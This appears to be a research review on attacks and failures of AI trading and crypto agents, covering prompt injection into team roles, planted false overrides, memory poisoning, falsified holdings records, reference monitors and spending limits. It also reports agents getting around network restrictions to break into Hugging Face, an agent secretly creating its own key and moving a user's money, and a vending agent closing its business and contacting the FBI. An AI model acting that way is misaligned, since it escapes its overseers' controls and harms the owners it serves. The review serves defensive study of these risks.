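The overall rates depend on the mix of attacks, and an attacker who knows about the group chat flaw will use that channel every time. Only four attacks used code repositories, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs and confidence intervals would make the uncertainty clearer. Newer models have since replaced the five tested, so the results describe early 2026. They are also hard to compare with the 14% that Wang and Saxena measured for planted instructions, because Wang and Saxena's agent could only name a trade, while an attacker can ask an agent with a mailbox and a wallet to do much more.

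### One compromised member of a trading team

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) examined what happens when an attack reaches one member of a team of models. The study used the TradingAgents design, in which analysts summarise news, social media and market data, two researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes an action, and a risk manager makes the final decision. The team ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and made one decision per day on each of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin for the 61 trading days of January to March 2026, a total of 305 asset-days. The tests replayed past data and used no real money.

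The attacker wanted the team to buy in one set of runs and to sell in another. Days on which the team would have done so anyway don't count, so the success rate is:

(days on which the attack changed the decision to the target) ÷ (days on which the decision without an attack differed from the target)

| Role attacked | Attacker's method | Target: sell | Target: buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaces 10% of articles with false ones | 21.8% | 19.1% |
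| Social media analyst | Adds instructions to 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Rewrites one debater's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Replaces the trader's objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Adds a false override to its input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Na and colleagues do not attribute the risk manager's figures to the role itself, because their test changed three other things at once. The risk manager decides last, so no other model can correct it, while the researchers' and trader's output still has to pass through it. The attacker also had far better access. Anyone can publish a false article, but adding text to the risk manager's input requires a way into the system. Finally, the planted text explicitly instructed the model to suspend its controls and specified which decision to make. Na and colleagues conclude that the model responsible for safety should not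 also make the final decision without a further check.

The attacker's access mattered more than the amount of false material. When the attacker replaced 80% of the news articles instead of 10%, the success rate for purchases rose only from 19.1% to 30.6%. Attackers do sometimes get inside access. Na and colleagues cite AIXBT, a crypto agent that transferred 55.5 ether (about $100,000) in March 2025 after somebody entered fraudulent prompts through its control panel.

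### When majority voting helps

In a second experiment, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, covering the market, social media and news, and connected them in four ways. In the centralised version, one model reads all three reports and decides. In the linear version, the analysts pass their work along a chain. In the hybrid version, they revise their reports after reading each other's, and a final step combines the results. In the decentralised version, there is no final model, and the analysts decide by majority vote.

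Voting protected GPT-4.1 well against attacks meant to cause a sale. When the attacker replaced the market analyst's objective, the attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases with voting and 55.7% in the centralised version. But false news meant to cause a purchase succeeded more often with voting (44.2%) than in the centralised version (23.6%).

The reason is that two votes out of three are enough. A compromised vote to buy therefore wins only when at least one of the two honest analysts also wants to buy. This was true on 44.6% of the days that counted, which almost exactly matches the attack's success rate. The success rate rose to 68.7% when both the news and social media channels were compromised. Part of the voting team's apparent safety also comes from inactivity, because it chose to hold on 96% of days when there was no attack.

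Na and colleagues summarise the four designs with a score for how much of a planted signal should survive:

APS = (1 − p) / (1 + k)

Here k is the number of extra steps in which models combine or revise reports, and p is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it does not. The centralised design scores 1, the linear one 1/2, the hybrid one 1/3 and the voting one 0. Across the four designs, the correlation between score and average success rate is 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3. However, the researchers devised the score after seeing the results, and across individual runs the correlation is only 0.18. One reason is that a model may repeat and strengthen a false report instead of diluting it. For Qwen3, false news meant to cause a sale succeeded most often in the hybrid design, where the analysts read each other's work.

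Every team design resisted attacks meant to cause a purchase better than a single agent did. With GPT-4.1, these attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against the single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the teams. The teams' advantage was smaller with Qwen3, where the rates were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for the teams.

### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack can control nearly every decision and still cost the owner little. Na and colleagues started with $100,000, changed one day's decision at a time, and recorded the effect on the final balance. The attack on the risk manager changed 97.2% of decisions but lost an average of only $43 per attempt, and the median successful attack did not change the balance. The attack on the researcher worked about half as often but lost more, an average of $60. Replacing the trader's objective gained the owner $40 on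 average because a few large gains outweighed many losses, though the median successful attack lost $85.

The rules of the simulation explain much of this. Buying invests the whole balance at the closing price, selling closes the position, and holding does nothing. Changing "hold" to "buy" has no effect if the account is already fully invested. If the change does cause a trade, the owner may gain or lose depending on where the price goes next, as in the replays of false news. With a stolen transfer, the owner loses the whole amount whatever the market does.

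Sustained attacks did more damage. Without an attack, the voting team beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.27 percentage points, the best result of the four designs. A steady supply of false news cut that lead to 0.27 points, and instructions planted in social media posts eliminated it. The centralised team's lead of 5.37 points shrank by 4.00 points under false news and by 1.45 points under planted instructions. These results cover five heavily reported assets over one quarter and leave out trading costs, so the ranking of the designs could easily change with other assets or periods, or once trading costs are included.

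### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should stop relying on the model to recognise attacks. Instead, a separate piece of software called a reference monitor should check everything an agent tries to do against a written policy, just as an operating system checks that a program has permission before letting it open a protected file. The monitor would then block any payment the policy doesn't permit, whether an attacker, an error or a misaligned goal led the agent to propose it.

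The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that each violated at least one established security principle. In one case, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. Its developers had exempted a command that seemed harmless, and an attacker could use it to send out secret keys. The monitor has to cover every route by which data can leave, including unexpected ones.

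Zhao and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on OpenClaw with GPT-5.3-Codex. One layer searched incoming text for known signs of injection, and a second allowed each action the agent requested, blocked it or sent it for human review. No attack achieved its goal. In separate tests on ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 actions. But the researchers designed its rules for the attacks in their test, so a new attack might get through. The result also assumes that the human reviewer refuses harmful requests, which a tired or hurried owner may not do.

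Some attacks would remain possible even if an agent perfectly separated data from commands. Suppose an owner asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and an attacker has changed the wallet address on it. The invoice contains no hidden instruction, but the agent copies the attacker's address into the payment as it carries out the owner's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that false data can corrupt an agent's actions through the details it passes to its tools. A list of approved addresses would stop this payment, but no such list can show whether a report about a company is true. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, classifies a poor decision that complies with the policy as a reliability problem outside its guarantees. The owner still loses the money, though a spending cap can limit the amount.

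The policy is also hard to write. "Pay only these five addresses" is easy to enforce, but "sell if the reason for buying disappears" depends on judgement. If a language model translates instructions like the second into rules, its mistakes become part of the policy.

Even if a monitor labels social media posts as untrusted, it is hard to block the orders based on them, because a model mixes everything it reads and nobody can yet tell reliably which source influenced an answer. It is safest to assume that one untrusted post affects the whole output. A trading agent that reads public news would then need approval for almost every order, which defeats much of its purpose.

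Such controls may still be needed even if models improve. The position paper accepts that model training can greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that a model's behaviour can vary between runs and that attackers can keep searching for wording that works. One success in fifty attempts is still a serious risk for a wallet whose payments nobody can reverse. Some researchers expect better models to make the controls unnecessary, and the low attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 outside group chat give them some support.

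Others doubt that outside controls can contain a capable agent. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents used a shared software service to get around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The position paper responds that the controls were incomplete, because the service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair, but it shows how much such controls depend on people finding and closing every gap. Bankr's developers, for example, had a simple and effective rule against commands from Grok but lost it in a rewrite.

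## Memory, account records and long runs

An agent can lose its owner's money even when no one attacks it, if it acts on a wrong record of the owner's holdings. The risk grows as a run gets longer, because later decisions rely more on what the agent saved earlier.

### Three records of one account

A trading agent that works for days uses three versions of its owner's account. The context holds the recent conversation and tool results and disappears when the session ends. Stored memory holds notes that the program around the model keeps from one session to the next. The ledger is the record kept by the broker or the blockchain, and it alone determines what the owner has. The context and stored memory are copies that match the ledger only if something keeps them up to date.

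*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for planted memories, describes the use of memory in two steps:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Before session t, the program searches the memory left by the previous session, M_{t−1}, for entries relevant to the user's request, x_t, and adds the result, c_t, to the context. After the session, it updates the memory using τ_t, the record of everything the model did and read. These formulas have no separate term for the ledger, so ledger data enters the memory only if the agent looked up the account during the session. An error saved on Monday can therefore still affect a trade on Friday.

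If an agent sells its four shares and the program crashes before saving the sale, the memory still lists four shares but the ledger lists none. Summaries can cause a similar mismatch. Programs shorten old messages to fit the limited context, and "bought four shares, ordered four more, not yet filled" can become "bought eight shares". An attacker or a software fault can also write a false entry directly into the memory.

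Sometimes an agent's record of its holdings diverges from the actual account even though nobody has tampered with either. In one test in *TradeTrap*, an agent received false prices and news, but its holdings data was left unaltered. The false prices showed Apple and Microsoft shares crashing and then recovering. The agent bought during the apparent crash and sold everything the next day. On the third day, it acted as if it still held nine Apple shares and made no trades.

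### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 52,439,283 LOBSTAR tokens, its entire holding of a cryptocurrency named after it, instead of about $300 worth.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent on OpenClaw a few days earlier and given it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created the LOBSTAR token and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent regularly picked people who begged for money in replies to its posts on X, bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, and sent it to them with a mocking comment.

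Pash described the accident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote under the pen name pashpashpash. OpenClaw keeps the current conversation, a set of files that it loads at the start of every session, and a search index over those files. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then summarises the older messages.

This time the session crashed before it reached that point. A tool name longer than 200 characters made the model's provider reject every request, including any request to summarise the conversation, so Pash had to start a new session. The files survived, but the agent had never written down that it held about 52 million tokens. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old conversations, and it relearned its routine of giving tokens away but not its balance.

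An X user called treasure David then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It treated the whole balance as the amount it had just bought and sent all of it.

A competing explanation is a decimal error. According to ForkLog, an X user called Branch suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from a software interface and sent a thousand times as many. Chloe (2026), in *Uncle was pinched by a lobster*, lists both this error and the lost balance as points of failure.

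Pash's explanation fits better because the transfer emptied the wallet. If the agent had calculated the right amount from the token's price and then misplaced the decimal point, it would have sent its whole balance only by coincidence. The decimal theory looks plausible largely because the balance happened to be worth roughly a thousand times the intended gift.

However, Pash doesn't explain why the agent accepted a balance about a thousand times larger than $300 could buy. If it misread 52,439,283 as 52,439.283, the number would have looked about right, so both errors may have contributed. Pash could inspect the agent's records, while Branch seems to have inferred the cause from the amounts. The blockchain shows that the transfer happened but not why, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

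Chloe also describes the plea for the uncle as social engineering, which means manipulating the agent with a made-up story. The story explains why the agent gave something, but such gifts were routine and Pash found them amusing, so it doesn't explain the amount. The accident was a robustness failure, in which the agent handled a crash badly while doing something its owner allowed.

Reports of the loss range from $40,000 to $450,000. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them, which matches the agent's post about "a quarter million dollars". SolanaFloor gives $441,000 for the same moment, and Pash gives roughly $450,000. These three estimates are the number of tokens times a market price that was changing fast. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and got only around $40,000, because there were few buyers and his sale pushed the price down. The same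 tokens were nominally worth almost $550,000 when SolanaFloor wrote its article.

The $40,000 is the best estimate of what a quick sale of the tokens would have raised. The owner had also received nearly all of them for free. Publicity about the mistake then increased trading in LOBSTAR, which generated fees for the agent's wallet, and Pash says the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. He ended up with more than the $50,000 he had put in, but other owners should not expect the same result from such an error.

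### Planted memories

Lobstar Wilde lost a true fact, but an agent can also retrieve a false one that somebody has planted in its memory. This is called memory poisoning, and the agent treats the planted entry as part of its own history. Instructions planted in a web page or email usually have to work while the agent is reading them, but a poisoned memory can go unused for weeks until somebody makes a request that leads the agent to retrieve it.

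Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, planted a false memory in an agent built on ElizaOS, a framework for crypto agents. They sent the agent a message on Discord that contained an invented conversation, formatted like the program's own records, and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but the program stored the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer some cryptocurrency, the agent sent it to the attacker's address. The attack crossed from Discord to X because ElizaOS used a single memory for all its users and apps. The transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost money.

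The researchers had already tried to defend against ordinary prompt injection by enclosing outside text in labels and telling the model to treat anything inside them as data. This stopped a simple request for money in a reply on X, but failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The stored record of that transfer made the attacker's request look routine.

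Patlan and colleagues measured the problem with CrAIBench, a set of 135 simulated multi-step crypto tasks, such as transfers, trades and DAO votes, and 564 attacks on them. On the strongest of the four models tested, prompt injection almost never worked, but planted memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. The test also placed the false entries directly in the retrieved memory, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could get them there.

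Extra training protected against planted memories much better than warnings did. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary tasks. On single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, while warnings in the instructions stopped only about 30% of attacks. The trained model also did slightly better on the tasks when there was no attack. But the training examples resembled the test, and the researchers did not report its results on the longer tasks, where an agent has to combine information from several places.

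Later work suggests the problem has outlasted those models. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a range of newer memory systems and found that planted entries still worked. Filters that inspect an entry when the program saves it were much less effective against attacks more complex than a plainly false statement. For example, an attacker can split harmful content across several entries that each look innocent, or write an entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

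*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents designed to save and retrieve more are also easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks on memory. Saving more, the obvious remedy for Lobstar Wilde, could therefore make the agent easier to exploit. An agent doesn't need to keep its balance in memory, because it can read the balance from the ledger whenever it needs it. Its memory can then be limited to things the ledger does not contain, such as the reason for a purchase, which leaves less for an attacker to falsify.

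### Falsified holdings and misleading returns

*TradeTrap* tested how an agent's returns change when its record of its holdings is wrong. It replayed October 2025 prices for about 100 large US shares, including technology shares, from the NASDAQ-100 index. Each agent started with $5,000 and no shares, and the simulation left out trading costs. There were two types of agent, which the paper calls adaptive and procedural. Adaptive agents choose which tools to use and when. Procedural agents always go through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution.

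In the memory attack, the researchers periodically added invented trades to the file where an agent stores its positions. The entries had realistic times and prices and showed the agent selling what it owned and buying something else. In the second attack, state tampering, they changed the answer the agent received when it queried its positions, without changing the files. A separate log recorded the true positions. The table shows the return over the month.

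| Attack | Adaptive, no attack | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, no attack | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trades in memory | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| State tampering | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The large loss came from a loop of repeated selling. The false answer always gave the procedural agent a positive share count. Suppose the agent owns ten shares and sells five to reduce its position. The next day the program again reports ten, so the agent sells another five, and on the third day it sells five shares it doesn't have. The simulation allowed short sales, so the agent ended up owing shares while their price rose. Each sale added cash, which made the account look healthier to anyone who checked only the cash balance. The account's true value fell to $1,928.82, which works out to a loss of 61.4%, slightly more than the table gives. On average,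 the agent's positions were more than six times its capital, and a real broker's borrowing rules would probably have stopped it much earlier.

The adaptive agent received the opposite false answer, that it owned none of an asset, so it bought more at every decision and ended up with much of its money in that asset. The market rose that month, so the agent earned more than it had without the attack.

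An owner who looked only at the return would have thought the agent was doing well, and common risk measures would not have helped much. The Sharpe ratio, which compares return with how much it varies, fell only from 5.72 to 5.28. The Calmar ratio, which divides the annual return by the largest drawdown (the fall from an earlier high), improved. Portfolio concentration was a better warning, since the largest position rose from an average of 26% of capital to 44%. Comparing the agent's stated holdings with the true log would have exposed the error after the first purchase.

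*TradeTrap* concludes that procedural agents resist false news better than adaptive ones but are especially vulnerable to corrupted records. The first claim has some support, but the second doesn't follow from the state-tampering results, because the two types received opposite false answers. One answer led to repeated buying in a rising market, and the other to repeated short selling. In the memory attack, where both faced invented trades, the adaptive agent's return fell by 5.93 percentage points and the procedural agent's by only 1.16, though this still turned the procedural agent's small gain into a loss. The tables give one figure per condition for a single month, so smaller differences could be chance.

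### What goes wrong over long runs

An agent that makes individual decisions well may still fail over months, because one wrong belief affects every decision after it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, emails suppliers, restocks the machine and sets prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save information in a notepad and two databases. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. One person also did the task once, over five hours.

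| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

The best model beat the human on average, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Most failures began after a supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent acted as if the goods had already arrived. It got an error when it tried to restock because the delivery was due later that day, and waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

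The agents often kept acting on the mistake. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, with $476 still in the account. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods that had in fact arrived. For about 1,300 messages in another run, o3-mini described its tool requests in ordinary sentences instead of using the required format. The agents recovered in a few runs, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed the date on a delivery email.

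Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history to read and found that it did worse with more. Across nine models, there was little correlation (0.167) between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day in its notepad but never read one back, although writing them may have helped the model reason.

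These models are now old, and the benchmark has become harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive variant with an average of $11,182. This is not directly comparable with the 2025 result of $2,218 because the run is longer and the rules differ, but an agent that stopped selling after three months could hardly have made $11,182. The second version's main score is the average balance over five runs. An owner with one agent also needs to know how bad the worst run was, which an average can hide. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, likewise notes that final results alone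 reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Real customers add problems that are hard to simulate. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, ran an experiment called Project Vend. Claude managed stock, prices and orders at a small office shop in San Francisco for several weeks. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, the shop lost money at first, partly because of an unscrupulous discount scheme. A correct ledger would not have prevented such a loss, because it has more to do with judging customers.

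An agent's goal can also change over a long run even though its owner has not changed the instructions, which is known as goal drift. The Claude run that ended with a report to the FBI is a small example. Under the rules, the business failed if it could not pay its fee for ten days in a row, but the agent treated ten days without sales as failure and closed the business while it still had enough money to pay the fee for months. In another run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location and looked into permits for a new site, when the real problem was that it had not stocked the machine. Vending-Bench was not designed to measure drift, so these cases show only that it can happen.

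Summaries are another possible cause. Suppose an owner tells a copilot in conversation never to put more than $500 into one company. If the program later shortens that conversation and leaves out the limit, the agent may buy $2,000 worth because it can no longer read the limit. This would look like an alignment failure to the owner, but the remedy is the same as for a lost balance. OpenClaw loads its files into every new session, so a limit written in them survives a reset that would erase one mentioned only in conversation. The model may still not follow it, and only a limit enforced by other software is certain to hold.

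### Reconciliation, checkpoints and expiring permissions

Accountants reconcile a company's books by comparing them with the bank's statement. Software can do the same for an agent before each order:

difference = ledger balance − (last confirmed balance + recorded receipts − recorded payments)

If the difference isn't zero, the software blocks new orders until it finds the cause. With Lobstar Wilde, it would have been enough to subtract the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. This gives the number of tokens just bought, whatever the agent remembers about the rest. Pash recommends checking the balance before and after a transaction.

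The comparison has to use a separate route to the ledger. In the state-tampering test, the true log was correct, but a check through the same falsified interface would have missed the tampering. Ordinary wallet software can also show the wrong balance. In *wallet*, a bug report for Bitcoin Core, a program for running a Bitcoin wallet and network node, mzumsande (2025) described how this could happen if the power failed just after the network had replaced its most recent block of transactions. It is therefore safer to check against the blockchain itself, through a different provider if possible.

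Reconciliation must also allow for transactions in progress, or it will raise an alarm over every order that a broker has accepted but not yet filled. The vending agents made the opposite mistake when they counted goods in transit as stock. A record that lists ordered, pending and completed transactions separately avoids both mistakes.

Checking an agent's memory against the ledger won't catch every false entry. If a planted entry tells the agent to send all future payments to a new address, the balances will match before the first payment, and they will still match afterwards if the agent records it correctly. The ledger doesn't show where the owner wanted the money to go. Stopping this attack requires a list of approved addresses that the agent can't edit.

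A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can resume after a crash. OpenClaw's prompt to save important facts ran only when the conversation was nearly full, so it offered no protection against a sudden failure. Software can instead save the account's state after every transaction, without relying on the model to choose what to save. It should also record each payment under a unique reference number before sending it. If the program crashes between sending and confirming a payment, it can look up that number when it restarts instead of paying twice.

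Restoring a checkpoint also restores any false entry it contains. To undo a memory attack, the owner has to know when the false entry first appeared, which requires a record of where each entry came from. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* recommends that an agent operate cautiously after any restart until it has rebuilt its context. For a trading agent, that could mean reading the account and proposing orders, with the owner approving each order until the records agree.

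Permissions that expire limit how long an outdated instruction or a false memory can cause harm. An owner might allow a copilot to buy a pair of trainers within the next seven days, after which it must ask again. Coinbase introduced a related control, spending caps for agent wallets, eleven days before the Lobstar Wilde transfer, according to BlockEden.xyz. The owner can limit the size of each payment and the total spent in a session. Such a cap would have reduced the damage, but it would not have corrected the agent's mistaken view of its balance.

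A per-session limit can also fail if an agent keeps crashing, because each restart could renew its allowance. A daily or weekly limit prevents this. An agent whose permission expires overnight may be unable to sell as prices fall. Its owner could let it keep selling after the deadline, but only shares that the broker confirms are in the account. Without that condition, an agent with a false record of its holdings could keep selling shares it doesn't own, as the procedural agent did.

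## Orders, wallet keys and spending limits

Checking an agent's records protects the owner only if it happens before a mistaken order becomes final. The owner can cancel an unfilled order at a broker. On a blockchain, a payment usually becomes irreversible within seconds or minutes of being signed, so almost every useful check has to happen before signing.

### How an order reaches a broker

To connect an outside agent to Robinhood, a customer signs in to Robinhood and approves the connection. The agent's software receives a token, a string of characters that identifies it in later requests, so it doesn't need the customer's password. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, a guide for users of one agent platform, describes an extra precaution. Robinhood sends the customer back to a page that cannot verify who they are, so that page stores no credentials. The customer has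 to complete the link from their own signed-in dashboard.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can see the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can place trades only in the separate agentic account. An attacker who takes over the agent can't sell the main portfolio through this connection, but can see what it holds.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that an agent can use to simulate an order and get warnings, another to place the order, and a third to cancel it while it is still open. If the owner has told the agent to act without asking, the order can reach Robinhood before any person has seen it. Robinhood then checks that the account can cover the order and sends it for execution.

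How long a trader has to cancel an order depends on its type. A market order, which trades at the best available price, usually fills almost immediately for a heavily traded share. A limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better, can stay open for hours. US shares and cash change hands one business day after the trade, but the owner can't back out during that time. Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices, but this won't help someone who sold at a normal price because of a false headline.

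Disconnecting the agent doesn't cancel its orders either. Robinhood employees tested the company's own agent before its release under the *AI Agent Agreement*. Under those terms, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel or reverse an order that Robinhood has already received. The terms don't cover customers, but a stop button for customers probably works in much the same way.

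### How a payment leaves a wallet

An agent with its own wallet trades without a broker. Its program writes a transaction that names a recipient and an amount, or a smart contract to call, and signs it with the wallet's private key. Computers on the network check that the signature is valid, the account holds enough money, and the transaction has not already run. They don't check whether the recipient is right or the amount makes sense.

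On Ethereum, the sender can try to replace a pending transaction with another that offers a higher fee, but often has only seconds to do so. Once the network confirms the payment, the owner generally depends on the recipient to return the money. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen tokens if they hear of the theft before the thief exchanges the tokens for something else.

If a wallet's key is in a file that the agent can read, the agent can sign payments itself, and a single mistake by the model can lead directly to a payment. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes a wallet whose keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, where neither the prompt nor the model has access to them. The agent can request a payment but can't sign it. But the owner then depends on Coinbase to be online and to sign legitimate payments.

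### Leaked keys and a hijacked dashboard

Owockibot was an experimental agent that built apps and collected user feedback. Its developers, who had also created Gitcoin (a platform that funds open-source software), gave it a treasury for this work. In February 2026, the keys to its hot wallet (one whose keys are on an internet-connected computer) leaked through a public code repository. The experiment ended five days later, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news.

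MEXC attributes the leak to the bot, but exactly how it happened is unclear. It was a robustness failure if the model published the keys or gave them to somebody who asked, and a conventional access-control mistake if a person or an ordinary script uploaded them. The agent had no need to see the keys, so keeping them in a separate signing service would have protected against both.

The theft of 55.5 ether from AIXBT was mainly an access-control failure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker got into the bot's dashboard at 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two prompts that told the agent to transfer the ether. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) also attributes the theft to unauthorised dashboard access. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, the bot's maintainer says the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation".

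The maintainer had an interest in defending the agent, but the explanation is plausible. The prompts arrived through the operators' dashboard, so a model might have obeyed them even if it resisted every instruction planted in outside text. Bankr had a similar problem with messages from Grok's account. Hiding the private key from the model would not have helped, because the attacker did not need it. A more secure login might have prevented the theft, and a payment cap or a list of approved addresses could have limited it.

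Hiding the key can also fail if the agent creates another one. Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* describes a test in which a user told an agent to buy $2 worth of tokens on the prediction market Polymarket. The purchase required a particular kind of signature, and the agent's software assumed that the agent held the private key. Without telling the user, the agent created its own key and a temporary address, and moved the money there from the user's wallet. No attacker was involved; the model made the error, although the software's design encouraged it. Cobo sells wallet infrastructure and has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, but the lesson for wallet design is sound. A wallet that pays only approved addresses would have refused the transfer.

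### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Trading firms learned how much missing checks can cost long before language models could place orders. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an obsolete function kept sending orders because it didn't register that earlier ones had been filled. Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares.

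The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to software that could block orders. Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Exchanges later cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved especially far, so Knight bore the loss on the rest.

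The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous, and brokers must keep control of those systems. In 2013, Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

This rule protects markets and brokers from large failures more than it protects a small customer from a bad agent. If an agent sells all the shares in a $1,700 account because of a false report, the order is tiny for the broker and passes every check, so the owner needs limits that match the account. An agent that signs its own transactions on a blockchain doesn't go through a broker's checks.

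### What published designs leave out

If no software enforces an instruction such as "never hold more than $500 of one share", it has the same weakness as Knight's $2 million limit. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena looked for enforceable limits in 15 academic designs. They rated each design on whether it could foresee a crash, react quickly, contain losses, and recover afterwards. They gave no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings and full credit in none. None of the reviewed papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.

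Six designs received partial credit for containing losses. TradingGroup, for example, has adjustable stop-losses, which sell a position once its price falls to a chosen level. No credit means only that the paper doesn't describe a control, and someone building a working agent from it could add one.

The researchers also examined the code of the seven designs with an official release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched each release three times for the relevant controls, and a separate program searched for patterns such as order submission and risk limits. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss value is a field the model fills in when it writes its report. Another release includes a stop-loss strategy but never uses it.

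Some risk controls described in papers are missing or inactive in the released code. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code has neither. FinMem's code includes a cautious mode that never switches on.

All seven releases are research prototypes that produce trading decisions or test strategies on past prices, but contain no code that sends orders to a broker. Running one as released can't lose money in the market. The missing limits are therefore not evidence that anyone has lost money, but they become a problem if somebody connects the output to a brokerage account and assumes the design already includes protection. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, so many people have at least looked at it.

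The audit also found ways that credentials could leak. When FinRobot fails to download a company filing, one of its tools sends the model an error message containing the access token for the data service. ContestTrade and FinRobot both run code the model writes on the user's computer without isolating it. A planted headline could therefore cause harmful code to run on a machine that also stores a broker token or private key. Wang and Saxena found this vulnerability by reading the code and do not report any thefts that used it.

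Speed is another reason to keep limits outside the model, since ordinary software can compare a price with a limit in a fraction of a second. TradingAgents needs more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. Wang and Saxena give about 10 seconds as typical for daily trading and under 0.1 seconds for conventional algorithmic trading. An investor who trades once a day may not mind a four-minute wait in a calm market, but the AP hoax did its damage in three minutes, so a stop-loss that depended on this agent's next decision would have come too late.

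Some other projects do enforce limits in code. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examines agents that trade options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. An option's buyer can lose only the price paid for it, called the premium, but someone who sells a call option without owning the shares has to deliver them however expensive they become. If the agreed price is $100 and the shares rise to $180, a standard contract for 100 shares costs the seller $8,000, less the premium received.

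One agent in the study can open positions only by buying options, and its code caps how much it can spend. The owner can therefore lose no more than the premium paid. Another agent runs ten checks in ordinary code before it calls the model, which can only veto the trade. False news might lead the model to veto a good trade, but can't make it start a bad one. The owner gives up most of the flexibility that people use language models for.

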